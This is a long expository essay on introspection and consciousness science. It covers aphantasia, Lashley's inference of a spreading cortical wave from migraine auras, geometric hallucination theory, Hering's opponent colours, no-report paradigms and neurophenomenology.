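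People with aphantasia may have images and be bad at noticing them, as Schwitzgebel's view of introspection might suggest. Phillips, who has aphantasia, doubts this because he can easily hear sounds in his head and compare the two senses. If he had visual images without noticing them, he would have to be good at introspecting on imagined sounds and hopeless at introspecting on images. His case is fairly common. About 30 per cent of people with aphantasia report that they lack only visual imagery, while 24 per cent report no imagery in any sense.

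The philosopher Bence Nanay suggests instead that people with aphantasia have unconscious images. *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) seems to support this. The researchers could tell what people were trying to imagine from activity in the primary visual cortex, equally well in people with and without aphantasia. UNSW, the university where some of them work, announced in *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) that any images "remain unconscious to the individual".

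This claim goes further than the results support. In people with ordinary imagery, a computer trained on brain activity during seeing could recognise what they were imagining. In people with aphantasia it could not, and the activity was on the opposite side of the brain from where seeing would produce it. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) argue in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that activity so unlike perception should not count as imagery. Cabbai and colleagues got a different result in *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025). They could not tell what people with aphantasia were deliberately trying to imagine, and succeeded only when people listened to suggestive sounds such as a cat's miaow.

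Purkart, Delem and colleagues (2025), in *Are there unconscious visual images in aphantasia?*, looked for unconscious images without asking anyone to imagine anything. They had 151 people repeatedly name the colour of red horizontal and blue vertical stripes. Then they flashed a red or blue circle, followed by stripes, and asked which way the stripes ran. People with ordinary imagery answered faster when the stripes ran in the direction earlier paired with the circle's colour, but the 89 people with aphantasia did not. Purkart and colleagues conclude that people with aphantasia cannot form the images at all. This is good evidence against unconscious images of that kind, but the test may not measure imagery alone, because a red circle might also bring "horizontal" to mind without any image.

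### A questionnaire that asked about only one kind of image

Phillips thinks people with aphantasia answer the VVIQ correctly but that the questionnaire covers too little. He distinguishes images of how things look, including their colour and brightness, from spatial imagery, which represents where things are and how they are arranged. To rotate a shape mentally, someone needs to keep track of its parts but not its colour, so she could do it while truthfully reporting that she sees nothing. One of Galton's lowest-ranked men may have been describing something similar when he said he had no mental pictures but remembered where a word came on a page.

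People with aphantasia report spatial imagery when asked about it. They score at least as high as other people on questions such as whether they can easily rotate three-dimensional figures in their minds. In 2003 Dean and Morris found that people's performance on rotation tests was related to how easily they said they could picture and turn the test shapes, but not to their VVIQ scores. Those people may partly have been judging how hard they had found the test. Still, brain scans support the distinction between spatial imagery and images of objects. *Network-Resolved and Frequency-Specific EEG–fMRI Representational Similarity Analysis of Visual Imagery* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 46 experiments, also from 2026, in which the two mainly activated different visual pathways.

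Phillips's account explains both the normal rotation times and the missing pupil response, since that response would require an image of brightness. It fits less well with the few findings suggesting that people with aphantasia have worse memory for pictures, though he argues that they may just be more cautious about what they report or draw.

If he is right, people can say fairly accurately whether they have visual images, provided that the questions separate one kind of image from another. But the evidence doesn't support inferring a picture-like format from a picture-like experience. People take longer to compare two shapes when one has been turned further, whether they see a shape turning in their minds, say they see nothing, or have been blind from birth and compare the shapes by touch. So the format that produces those times, whatever it is, doesn't require the experience of a picture.

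## Working out brain mechanisms from what an experience looks like

Someone who pictures a room cannot tell from the image whether the brain stores anything like a picture. But the form of an experience has sometimes led scientists to a correct conclusion about the brain. In 1941 the American psychologist Karl Lashley worked out from his own migraines how fast a disturbance crosses the visual cortex, decades before brain scanners could track one.

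### A blind patch that grows

Some people have an aura before a migraine headache. Typically they see a flickering, jagged arc near the centre of vision, which expands outwards over 5 to 20 minutes and leaves a temporary blind patch behind it. Lashley drew the outline of his blind patch at intervals during an attack, marking the centre of his gaze and noting the time.

Lashley's auras affected the same side of the view in both eyes. A fault in one eye would have affected only that eye, so the cause was probably in the brain, beyond the point where signals from the two eyes come together. Lashley placed it in the primary visual cortex, or V1, which contains a map of the visual scene. A blind patch spreading across the scene could be caused by a disturbance spreading across this map.

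*Aura and Head pain* explains how he estimated its speed. He took V1 to be 67 millimetres long, and the patch needed about 20 minutes to grow from the centre of vision to the outer edge, which gives roughly 3 millimetres a minute. Nerve impulses travel thousands of times faster, so he was not seeing ordinary signals spread. He suggested that a wave of intense activity caused the flicker, and that the cells behind the wave stopped working for a while and left him blind there.

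Lashley's reports were easier to check than most descriptions of experience. A person who says part of her view is missing should fail to notice a dot placed there, but nobody can test in the same way whether the arc looks jagged to her.

### The speed of the wave

The estimate also depends on an accurate map of V1, which gives far more room to the centre of vision than to the edges. Jonathan Horton and William Hoyt revised the human map in *The representation of the visual field in human striate cortex* (1991). They compared scans of patients' brain damage with the parts of the scene that each patient could no longer see, and found that the older map had given central vision too little space. Their formula is

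M = 17.3 / (E + 0.75)

where E is the distance from the centre of gaze in degrees, and M is the length of cortex, in millimetres, that deals with one degree at that distance. One degree takes up about 9.9 millimetres of cortex near E = 1, but only 0.8 millimetres near E = 20. Adding up all the small steps from 1 degree to 20 gives the length of the path:

17.3 × ln(20.75 / 1.75) ≈ 43 mm

A wave moving at 3 millimetres a minute would cover this in about 14 minutes, which is within the usual length of an aura.

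| Distance of the edge from the centre of gaze | Cortex crossed since 1 degree | Time since 1 degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 8 mm | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 degrees | 21 mm | 6.9 minutes |
| 10 degrees | 31 mm | 10.5 minutes |
| 20 degrees | 43 mm | 14.3 minutes |

A wave that crosses the cortex at a constant speed will therefore seem to speed up. Its edge takes 2.6 minutes to move from 1 degree to 2, but less than 4 minutes to move from 10 degrees to 20. Someone who knew only what the aura looked like would probably conclude that the disturbance was accelerating.

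The 14 minutes is a rough figure. *Cortical distance unifies the extent of parafoveal contour interactions* gives a range of values for the two constants in such formulas, which put the path's length at 35 to 64 millimetres and the travel time at 12 to 21 minutes. The estimate also depends on direction, because points level with the centre of gaze take up more of V1 than points directly above or below it, according to *Unpacking the V1 map*. If Horton and Hoyt's formula holds out to 90 degrees, the whole path is about 83 millimetres, and Lashley's 20 minutes imply a speed of 4 millimetres a minute instead of 3.

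The shape of the patch is harder to interpret than its speed. One of Lashley's drawings has a notch where the patch is narrower. *Predicted Selective Increase of Cortical Magnification Due to Cortical Folding* points out that the wave in V1 may have been narrower there, or it may have had the same width everywhere and crossed a region where each degree of the visual field takes up more cortex. Only a better map of the cortex could distinguish between these explanations.

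### Finding the wave

Around the time Lashley was drawing his auras, the Brazilian physiologist Aristides Leão was recording electrical activity from the surface of rabbits' brains. He discovered a slow wave in which brain cells lose their normal electrical charge and then stop firing for several minutes. This wave, called spreading depression or spreading depolarisation, crosses human cortex at about 2 to 5 millimetres a minute, according to *State-of-the-art preclinical techniques to study the impact of spreading depolarizations*. Leão suggested that it causes migraine aura, but *The mysterious link between migraine aura and migraine headache* says that few people took notice until the 1980s, when studies of patients having auras showed changes in blood flow spreading gradually over the cortex.

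Hadjikhani, Sanchez del Rio and colleagues (2001), in *Mechanisms of migraine aura revealed by functional MRI in human visual cortex*, followed such changes in much finer detail. They studied five attacks in three men. One of the men, P.R., could bring on a migraine by playing basketball for about 80 minutes. He then lay in the scanner and watched a flickering checkerboard alternate with a black screen every 16 seconds. An aura began in two of his three sessions, and he squeezed a bulb when it did.

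Until then his visual cortex had responded normally to the checkerboard. After the aura began, the average signal rose by about 5 per cent for some three minutes, while the response to the checkerboard shrank. The signal then fell below its starting level and the response stayed weak, apparently matching the blind patch that followed the flicker. These changes moved at an average of 3.5 millimetres a minute from the part of the cortex that deals with the centre of vision towards the parts that deal with the edges, in step with what P.R. saw. They also appeared while the screen was black, so they were not just changes in his brain's response to the checkerboard.

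P.R.'s attacks began in V3A, not in V1 as Lashley would have expected. V3A is a neighbouring area that also has a continuous map of half the visual scene. A wave crossing either map could look like an expanding arc, so P.R. could not have learned from his aura where the wave started. Other auras may give better clues. *Aura Mapping* describes a participant whose flashing shards of light stayed in the lower left quarter of her view. This would make sense if the disturbance was in V2 or V3, which each have separate maps for the upper and lower parts of the scene. However, she saw no steady spread, and only one participant in that study consistently had classic expanding auras.

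The evidence on how an aura starts comes mainly from P.R., because Hadjikhani and colleagues could not scan the other two men until at least 15 minutes into their attacks. Their scanner measured blood oxygen rather than the electrical wave itself. Scalp recordings have not consistently shown the wave in migraine patients, and *Different vulnerability of fast and slow cortical oscillations to suppressive effect* describes clear recordings only from animals and people with acute brain injuries. *Heightened Sensitivity of the Hyperexcitable Occipital Cortex to Spreading Depression* (Medvedeva, Smirnova and Vinogradova, 2026) notes that most researchers nevertheless accept that the wave causes aura. Lashley's drawings gave a good estimate of the wave's speed, but he could not have learned from what he saw that the cells were losing their charge.

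### Tunnels, rays and spirals

In the 1920s the psychologist Heinrich Klüver studied what people see after taking mescaline. People described many different scenes, but the simple geometric patterns fell into four groups, which he called form constants: lattices such as honeycombs and chequerboards, cobwebs, tunnels and funnels, and spirals. In a report from 1913, someone saw a vast number of rotating rings of fine steel wire, whose centre drew back until they formed a deep tunnel. People see similar patterns in flickering light, during migraines and while falling asleep.

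*A Mathematical Theory of Visual Hallucination Patterns* (Ermentrout and Cowan, 1979) argues that these patterns come from the cortex. They appear even in total darkness, which counts against an older idea that people were seeing structures inside their own eyes, such as the web of blood vessels. In a 1963 study, LSD caused visual hallucinations in 13 of 16 blind people who already had spontaneous visual experiences, some of whom had no eyes.

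If the patterns arise in V1, the map that explains the speed of an aura should also explain their shapes. Away from the centre of gaze, each doubling of distance takes up roughly the same length of cortex. Horton and Hoyt's formula puts rings at 5, 10, 20 and 40 degrees about 11 or 12 millimetres apart. Leaving out constants, a point at distance r and angle θ from the centre of gaze has the cortical position

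x = ln r, y = θ

so that moving outwards in the scene means moving along x, and moving around the centre means moving along y. Straight stripes of activity on the cortex then correspond to three very different experiences.

| Stripes on the cortex | In the visual scene | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical (x is constant) | r is constant | Rings, like the inside of a tunnel |
| Horizontal (y is constant) | θ is constant | Rays spreading from the centre, like a funnel |
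| Slanting (y = ax) | θ = a ln r | Spirals |

This is the best reason to take the theory seriously. Rings, rays and spirals don't look much alike, and nobody could tell by inspecting them that they might be the same pattern at different angles. The map that connects them came from studies of animals' brains and the anatomy of the eye, not from hallucinations.

### How stripes could form

Ermentrout and Cowan proposed that the cortex produces stripes because active cells excite their near neighbours and inhibit cells further away. Small, random patterns of activity normally die out, but if a drug makes the cortex excitable enough, patterns with one particular spacing start to grow. The mathematician Alan Turing had described a similar process in 1952 to explain how an embryo could develop regular patterns.

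A simplified version with one kind of cell shows where the spacing comes from. The rate at which a striped pattern grows is

λ = −α + μW(q), with W(q) = e^(−a²q²) − e^(−b²q²)

Here α is how quickly activity fades, μ is how excitable the cortex is, and q is higher when the stripes are closer together. Excitation reaches a distance a and inhibition a longer distance b. If the stripes are very broad, q is close to 0 and the two terms cancel, so W is close to 0. If they are very fine, both terms are close to 0, because each cell's inputs from active and quiet stripes average out. W is therefore highest for stripes of some medium width. As μ rises, λ becomes positive for those stripes first, so they grow while all others still fade. λ does not depend on the stripes' direction, so the same process can produce tunnels, funnels and spirals.

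The theory assumes that drugs make the cortex more excitable, and Ermentrout and Cowan admitted that little was known about how. Their model also treated V1 cells as if they signalled only the position of a light, although most respond to edges at a particular angle. The model could not produce honeycombs or cobwebs, which look more like networks of lines than patches of light and dark.

Twenty-two years later, Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues, in *Geometric visual hallucinations, Euclidean symmetry and the functional architecture of striate cortex*, added what anatomists had since learned about these cells. Each cell connects to most of its neighbours within about half a millimetre. Its longer connections go mainly to cells that respond most to edges at the same angle, and tend to run in the same direction as those edges. With these connections, the model produced examples of all four of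 Klüver's groups. Researchers had discovered the connections with electrodes, dyes and optical imaging in cats and monkeys, and could hardly have inferred them from what the hallucinations look like.

Bressloff, Cowan and colleagues (2002), in *What Geometric Visual Hallucinations Tell Us about the Visual Cortex*, give a more precise check. People see about 30 to 36 stripes on average, which would be 2.4 to 3.2 millimetres apart on the cortex. That is roughly twice the width of a hypercolumn, a small block of V1 containing cells for edges at every angle. The match is encouraging but loose, because the paper's estimates of the width of a human hypercolumn range from 1.33 to 2 millimetres.

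One objection is that the patterns continue smoothly across the middle of the scene, even though V1 is split between the two halves of the brain. This might suggest that the patterns arise in a later area. Bressloff and colleagues reply that nerve fibres joining the two halves along the edge of V1 could keep the patterns lined up. Some studies have also found weaker activity in V1 than in later visual areas during hallucinations, but *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* points out that a hallucination could still start in V1 and grow stronger as it spreads.

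The wiring of V1 alone cannot determine which pattern appears. People in flickering light tend to see spirals and honeycombs at 15 to 20 flashes a second, but rectangles at about 10, according to *A Model for the Origin and Properties of Flicker-Induced Geometric Phosphenes*. *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations*, a review of such patterns, describes four competing accounts of how they arise and says that the question remains open. The map from scene to cortex is well established, but we have much less evidence that stripes of activity cross V1 while someone is hallucinating a tunnel.

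### What links an experience to the brain

All such inferences rely on an assumption about how experiences relate to brain activity. The American vision scientist Davida Teller called these assumptions linking propositions, and urged her colleagues to state them openly so that others could question them. The German psychologist G. E. Müller had set out several in 1896. He held that if two sensations are the same, similar or different, the brain processes behind them are too, and vice versa.

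*Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* (Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon, 2013) discusses a more cautious version that the British physiologist Giles Brindley proposed. If two stimuli send exactly the same signals from the sense organs to the brain, a person cannot tell the sensations apart. So if two sensations differ, the signals differed too, but identical sensations can come from different signals. For example, someone who has lost colour vision through damage to the cortex may see a red and a green as the same grey, even though the cones in her eyes respond to them differently.

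A difference between two sensations also doesn't show which brain cells are responsible for it. Teller and her colleague Edward Pugh used the term "bridge locus" for the cells whose activity directly underlies what a person sees. Cones in the eye respond differently to red and green, but most vision scientists think the bridge locus is somewhere in the brain.

Brindley distinguished Class A experiments, which test whether people can tell two things apart, from Class B reports of how things look. Morgan and colleagues mention a rough test that counts a task as Class A if a pigeon could learn it. A pigeon could learn to peck at the brighter of two lights, but no training could show that a line looked longer to it than it really was. The British physicist W. S. Stiles did only Class A experiments and declined even to say how many pure hues there are.

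Reports of how things look are also harder to separate from people's answering habits. Morgan and colleagues had people judge whether the middle one of three dots was above or below a line through the other two. When the researchers told them to answer "up" whenever they were unsure, the results shifted just as they would have if an illusion had made the dot look higher. This is a serious problem for reports of small effects, but answering habits are a poor explanation for reports of a spiral that fills someone's view.

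Brindley's cautious proposition would have allowed Lashley to conclude from a change in his vision only that something in his visual system had changed. To calculate a speed, he had to make the much stronger assumption that neighbouring points in a scene correspond to neighbouring points on the cortex. Other scientists could test that assumption on patients with brain injuries, without asking anyone to describe an aura.

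### Why no colour looks reddish green

In the 1870s the German physiologist Ewald Hering inferred how the brain handles colour from how colours look. He noticed that some colours look like blends, such as orange, which looks both reddish and yellowish, and purple, which looks both reddish and bluish. But no colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both yellowish and bluish. *Geometry of color perception. Part 2* quotes the psychologist David Krantz's description of what happens when someone adds more and more green light to a reddish light. The redness disappears before any greenness appears, and at the point in between, the light may look yellowish, bluish or colourless.

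Hering concluded that red and green are opposite states of a single process, which cannot be in both states at once. A second process would produce yellow and blue, and a third black and white. *From pictures to reality* stresses that he based this on the appearance of colours alone, before physiologists knew that nerve cells could oppose one another's activity. He needed the linking proposition that if two qualities never occur together in experience, the processes behind them must exclude each other.

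That proposition is weaker support for his theory than it seems. Hues form a circle in which each one resembles its neighbours, and any two on opposite sides lack a blend. No colour looks both orange and turquoise, for instance, yet Hering did not propose an orange–turquoise process. He chose red, green, yellow and blue because each has a version that looks pure, with no trace of any other hue. His theory therefore depends on these four hues really being special, as well as on the missing blends. The philosopher Valtteri Arstila examined the reasons philosophers give for dividing hues into pure and blended ones, and found none adequate.

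People may be able to see the missing blends under some conditions. In 1983 Hewitt Crane and Thomas Piantanida used an eye-tracker to hold the border between a red and a green stripe still on the retina, and some of their observers reported seeing a colour that was both reddish and greenish. Other researchers have questioned whether that description is accurate.

### Measuring the opposing colours

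For decades most scientists preferred the theory of Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz, in which the eye has three kinds of colour receptor. Hurvich and Jameson (1957), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, say its advantages were that it was simple and easy to quantify. They helped make Hering's theory quantitative too by measuring how much of one colour it takes to cancel another. For example, an observer looks at a bluish green light and adds red light until only blue is left. The amount of red needed measures how green the light was. Repeating this across the spectrum gives one curve for red and green and another for yellow and blue. The two theories are compatible, because three kinds of receptor could feed into opposing processes.

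The curves are weaker evidence for opposing processes in the brain than many scientists believed. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* reports that simulated observers produced similar curves even without opposing processes, as long as they started with three receptors and did the cancelling task. The shape of the curves may therefore come largely from the task.

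Physiologists then found cells that some colours excite and others inhibit. Many are in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. The cells resembled the opponent processes Hering had proposed, but their colour pairs didn't match his. Some of these cells compare signals from the cones that respond best to long wavelengths with signals from those that respond best to medium ones. Lights that change only this comparison range from pinkish red to bluish green. Other cells compare signals from the short-wavelength cones with signals from the other two kinds, and the corresponding lights range from violet to yellowish green.

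Violet lights can leave the first group of cells at their resting level and still look reddish. If those cells produced the red and green that people see, these lights would look neither reddish nor greenish. The cortex might combine signals from the two groups to produce Hering's pure hues, and *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* defends a physiological basis for those hues. Supporters of this view still have to find the cells that combine the signals.

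Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026) say in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance* that nobody has found fixed processes of this kind in the cortex. They scanned ten people who looked at coloured spirals and rated how red, yellow, green or blue each one was. The colours included each person's own pure hues, measured beforehand, and blends such as orange and lime. In and around hV4, a visual area that responds strongly to colour, similar hues produced similar activity whichever colour the person was rating. Patterns like Hering's appeared only in frontal and parietal areas, and they changed with the colour being rated. Those patterns may have come from judging colours in Hering's terms, as the task required, rather than just from seeing them.

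Other evidence counts against the theory. Textbooks often illustrate it with afterimages, such as the greenish patch people see after staring at something red, but *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* found that afterimage colours are not opposites in Hering's sense. Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering’s opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, reported evidence against the idea that everyone shares his four basic hues.

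In 2023 the same three researchers rejected the theory altogether. They argued that people can describe every colour without Hering's pairs, and that the brain has no inborn processes corresponding to them. They proposed instead that the retina compares signals from different cones because this encodes colour efficiently while preserving fine spatial detail, and that the colour categories people notice come later and reflect what they need to do with colour. Hering was right that the visual system sets some signals against others, but he was probably wrong about which ones. If Conway and colleagues are right, the absence of a reddish green is evidence about how people sort colours, not about the opposing cells that physiologists found.

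## Reports of experience combined with brain recordings

Lashley had to infer what his brain was doing from drawings of his own blind patch. Researchers can now record a person's brain while she reports what she experiences, and look for a neural correlate of consciousness. This is the minimum brain activity sufficient for a given experience. One difficulty is that reporting an experience also takes brain activity.

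### A changing experience of an unchanging picture

Many of these studies use binocular rivalry, as the tests of people without mental images did. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, the person mostly sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again. The usual explanation is that two groups of neurons, one for each picture, inhibit each other, and that the stronger group gradually weakens until the other takes over, with random fluctuations partly determining when.

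The picture stays the same, so brain activity that changes with the experience cannot simply be a response to the picture. Wilcke (2009) lists studies in which activity changed with what people said they saw at every stage of vision, from the relay between eye and cortex to areas that respond to whole objects. Activity in some frontal and parietal areas did too.

These studies all depend on reports. The scanner shows activity rising and falling, but researchers can't tell which rises go with seeing the face until they compare the recording with what the person said.

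Early studies also found that frontal areas were more active when people's experience switched on its own than during a "replay", in which the experimenter swapped one picture for the other. Some researchers concluded that the back of the brain supplies the contents of an experience and the front makes them conscious. This would fit global workspace theory, according to which a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning and report. According to other theories, including integrated information theory, conscious perception occurs mainly at the back.

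But to report a switch in perception, a person has to notice it, decide what she is seeing and press a key. Tsuchiya and colleagues (2015), in *No-report paradigms*, argue that asking for reports has for decades biased the search for the neural correlates of consciousness.

### Taking away the report

In 2014 Stefan Frässle and colleagues used people's eye movements in place of their reports. They showed one eye stripes moving left and the other eye stripes moving right. A person's eyes reflexively drift in the direction she sees the stripes moving, jerk back and drift again. The researchers first checked that the drift predicted what people reported. They then compared brain activity when people reported switches in the direction they saw with activity when they only watched.

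According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness*, the extra frontal activity during rivalry almost disappeared when people only watched. Frässle and colleagues concluded that frontal activity has to do with introspection and action, not with perception.

The claim about perception goes further than the experiment supports. Like the earlier studies, this one subtracted brain activity during replay from activity during rivalry. People have much the same experiences in both, so the subtraction removes any activity the experiences share. If a frontal area helped people see leftward motion, it would do so in both conditions, and the result would not show it.

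*Is the frontal lobe involved in conscious perception?* (Safavi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2014) challenged the conclusion. Recordings from electrodes inside monkeys' brains, which pick up activity that a scanner misses, supported the challenge. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about what a monkey was seeing even when it had no report to make. However, in *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?*, the philosopher Ned Block notes that recordings from inside the skull have detected information in this region about complex features of what is seen but not about simple ones, and only briefly even when the perception lasts.

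Brain activity can also accompany a switch in experience because it helps cause the switch. *Human single neuron activity precedes emergence of conscious perception* describes recordings from patients during rivalry. Neurons in the medial frontal lobe became active about two seconds before the experience changed, and neurons in the medial temporal lobe about one second before. This early activity did not occur when the picture itself changed. Activity this early probably helps prepare the new experience and is unlikely to be its correlate.

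### Taking away the thought

A person who doesn't report what she sees may still think about it. Block (2019), in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, calls this the "bored monkey" problem. A monkey that spends hours watching stripes with nothing else to do may start to wonder about them, and its thoughts will change whenever the stripes change direction. Electrodes in its prefrontal cortex could be recording those thoughts. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review of recordings from inside human brains, accepts that studies without reports don't rule out judgements people make privately.

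Block's remedy uses an experiment that Jan Brascamp and colleagues published in 2015. They showed each eye a different pattern of moving dots and changed the direction of the dots every 300 milliseconds. When the two eyes saw different colours, people easily noticed a switch from one eye's pattern to the other's. When the colours were the same, a switch looked like one more change of direction, and people detected it no better than chance. Brain scans detected extra frontal activity for the switches between colours but none for the unnoticed switches. Block takes this as some evidence that experience can change without any change at the front of the brain, though he accepts that finer recordings might reveal one.

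Phillips and Morales, in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms*, reply that people may have been thinking about the dots all along. The experiment ensured only that their thinking was the same during a switch as during the constant changes of direction. Those changes came several times a second and also altered what people saw. If the front of the brain contributes to experience, it would have been contributing throughout, and one more change would hardly show in the recordings, so both sides predict the same result.

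Block answers that random dots give people little to think about, since nobody can think "there's the face again". This makes it less likely that people's thoughts affected the results, but it doesn't answer the main objection. To match people's thoughts in two conditions, the experimenter has to make the conditions look alike, which also matches any brain activity that depends on how things look. In *The Methodological Puzzle of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2018), Phillips had already argued that no existing method, including studies without reports, can settle whether a person could have an experience that she can't think about or report.

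Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026) used inattentional blindness to study the brain's electrical responses to shapes that people had no reason to think about (*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*). As in other studies of this kind, some people who said they noticed nothing may have glimpsed the shape.

### Two views of what a report is good for

Dennett and the Chilean neuroscientist Francisco Varela disagreed about what researchers should do with reports. Dennett's heterophenomenology treats a report as evidence of what the person believes about her experience. He compares the investigator to an anthropologist who records everything a tribe says about its forest god without assuming that the god exists. If a woman says that her attention was "swallowed up" by a shape, the investigator has to explain why she says so, and the explanation may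 or may not be that her attention shifted suddenly.

In 1996, Varela proposed neurophenomenology, a method in which people train themselves to describe their experience and researchers use the descriptions to decide how to analyse the brain data. The data could then lead people to revise their descriptions.

In *Neurophenomenology*, Lutz and Thompson (2003) describe the training in three steps. The person sets aside her theories about what she is experiencing. She then turns her attention from what she sees to how she sees it, and waits for details to emerge without searching for them. She usually has to repeat the task many times before she can describe stable differences between attempts.

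Lutz and Thompson agree with Dennett that people make mistakes about their own minds and that investigators should stay neutral. But they argue that if he rejects training people to describe their experience, he will have only crude reports to explain, and if he accepts it, he is practising phenomenology under another name. Dennett could reasonably accept the training and keep his own name for the method. An investigator can train people to give finer descriptions without assuming that the descriptions are true, just as an anthropologist can ask better questions about the forest god without believing in it. The two methods differ less in the laboratory than their supporters suggest, because both would sort brain recordings by what people said and look for differences.

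### Categories that the participants chose

In 2002 Antoine Lutz, Varela and two colleagues published the first experiment of this kind. A person's brain responds differently each time she sees the same picture, and researchers usually treat these differences as noise and average them away. Lutz and colleagues suspected that some of the variation came from her state of mind just before the picture appeared.

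Four people stared at a pattern of random dots for seven seconds. The pattern then changed slightly so that each eye saw a different version, and a three-dimensional shape emerged. They pressed a button when they could see the whole shape and then briefly described the experience. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity throughout.

In earlier training sessions, participants had repeated the task while the experimenters asked open questions, such as what they had felt before and after the shape appeared. Participants worked out their own categories in these conversations, and the researchers grouped these categories by how ready participants had felt.

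| Category | What participants described |
|---|---|
| Steady readiness | Feeling present and well prepared, responding at once, and seeing the shape without surprise |
| Fragmented readiness | Trying to be ready, but with some tiredness, inner speech or small distractions, and slight surprise at the shape |
| Unreadiness | Being in the middle of a memory, plan or fantasy when the shape interrupted it |

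One participant added a state of open attention without active preparation, which he found quite different from steady readiness.

Lutz and Thompson give the fullest results for one participant. He responded after about 300 milliseconds when he had felt ready and about 600 when he had not. Before the shape appeared on the ready trials, electrodes over the front of his head picked up synchronised rhythms, meaning that the delay between peaks at different electrodes stayed constant. The unready trials showed no stable pattern of this kind. When the shape appeared, the rhythms at the front and back lost synchrony, which returned only slowly at the front. All four participants had stronger fast rhythms, between 30 and 70 cycles a second, before trials on which they felt ready.

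Averaging all the trials would have hidden the difference between the ready and unready states. The participant's average response time over 154 ready trials and 38 unready ones was about 360 milliseconds, which describes neither state well. The exact patterns of synchrony differed from person to person but stayed much the same in each person over several days, so averaging across people would have blurred them.

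The results are good evidence that the reports carried information about the participants' brains, but they don't show that participants knew by introspection how ready they were. Participants described each trial after pressing the button, so someone who noticed that she had been slow could have concluded that she wasn't ready. The brain activity before the shape appeared doesn't rule this out, because whatever made her slow was probably already affecting that activity. A stronger test would compare ready and unready trials with the same response time. If the brain activity still differed, the reports would have carried information about it that response times did not.

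How much the training contributed is also unclear, because nobody compared the participants' categories with a simple rating of attention from 1 to 5, which might have sorted the trials just as well. Two of the four participants produced their unready state on purpose, by fantasising, planning or picturing something, so their results do not show that they could detect a spontaneous lapse.

Training may also change the experience it is supposed to reveal, as Comte would have warned. Lutz and Thompson accept that it does, and compare the training to learning to taste wine. They say people can still learn something about the original experience from the changed one. That is possible, but a trained taster's description of a wine is weak evidence of how it tastes to a beginner. Lutz and Thompson leave open how far their results apply to untrained people.

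Reports of experience have also led researchers to re-examine brain recordings. Froese and Sykes, in *The pragmatics, embodiment, and efficacy of lived experience*, describe studies of people with epilepsy. Researchers had assumed that activity around the source of a seizure began to lose synchrony about five minutes beforehand. When patients learned to recall the period before a seizure in detail, some described changes that had begun hours before it. The researchers reanalysed recordings from inside patients' brains and found that synchrony had started to fall about five hours before the seizure.

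The patients' reports prompted this discovery, which is useful if it holds up. But the patients knew that a seizure had followed, which may have led them to interpret ordinary experiences as warnings. A longer recording also gives researchers more chances to find a dip in synchrony, so they would need to show that such dips are less common on days without a seizure. Froese and Sykes object that Varela wanted to show that experience itself affects the brain, while these studies show only that the two change together.

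### Inner speech in the scanner

Hurlburt's beeper method relies on training too, but participants don't choose the categories. Hurlburt, Alderson-Day and colleagues (2016) used it in *Exploring the Ecological Validity of Thinking on Demand* to test whether people's brains work the same way when they talk to themselves spontaneously as when a researcher tells them to.

Five people first lay in a scanner and imagined what written prompts described, such as "to say 'elephant'", for seven seconds each. They spent at least four days learning to describe randomly sampled moments of ordinary life, then returned to the scanner for nine 25-minute sessions with nothing to do. They made notes at each of four beeps per session, and interviewers questioned them as soon as they came out. The interviewers classified all 180 moments without knowing what the scanner had recorded.

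Inner speech occurred in 52 of these moments. The researchers looked at the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps to produce speech, and Heschl's gyrus, which receives signals from the ears.

| | Heschl's gyrus | Left inferior frontal gyrus |
|---|---|---|
| Inner speech on instruction | Less active | More active |
| Spontaneous inner speech | More active | No clear change |

The reversal in Heschl's gyrus appeared in all five people. It also appeared when the researchers compared only the 20 moments in which inner speech clearly dominated with the 85 in which it was clearly absent.

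Many experiments on inner speech tell people what to say to themselves, so they may be studying something unusual. But the instructed and spontaneous conditions also differed in other ways. People following instructions had to read a prompt, understand it and repeat a single word, which could explain the frontal activity. With five people, the study could also easily have missed a moderate frontal change during spontaneous inner speech.

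Hurlburt and colleagues suggest that some of the participants may not have spoken inwardly when told to. One of their reasons is that people are poor judges of how often they talk to themselves. Before the study, these participants thought they did so 72 per cent of the time on average, but inner speech turned up in 18 per cent of the moments the beeper sampled in their daily lives.

The scanner may have altered some experiences. Participants reported seeing something in imagination at 35 per cent of the beeps there, but two of them had never reported it in daily life. Hurlburt and colleagues chose to analyse inner speech because there was enough of it to study and because people who reported more of it in daily life also reported more of it in the scanner, not because it gave the best brain results. This matters when categories are flexible. If someone tested five kinds of experience in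 two brain areas, with a 5 per cent risk of a false result in each independent test, the chance of at least one false result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Fixing the categories first and then testing them on new recordings would avoid this.

### Models of how an experience unfolds

Recent work tries to connect reports and recordings through a mathematical model. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) describes computational phenomenology as an attempt to build the structure of an experience into a model that researchers can compare with behaviour and the brain. Such models often treat perception as prediction. They represent attention, for example, as the weight, or "precision", that the brain gives to a signal. In 2025 Lars Sandved-Smith, Lutz and colleagues proposed a framework of this kind for studying both what people experience and how they experience it.

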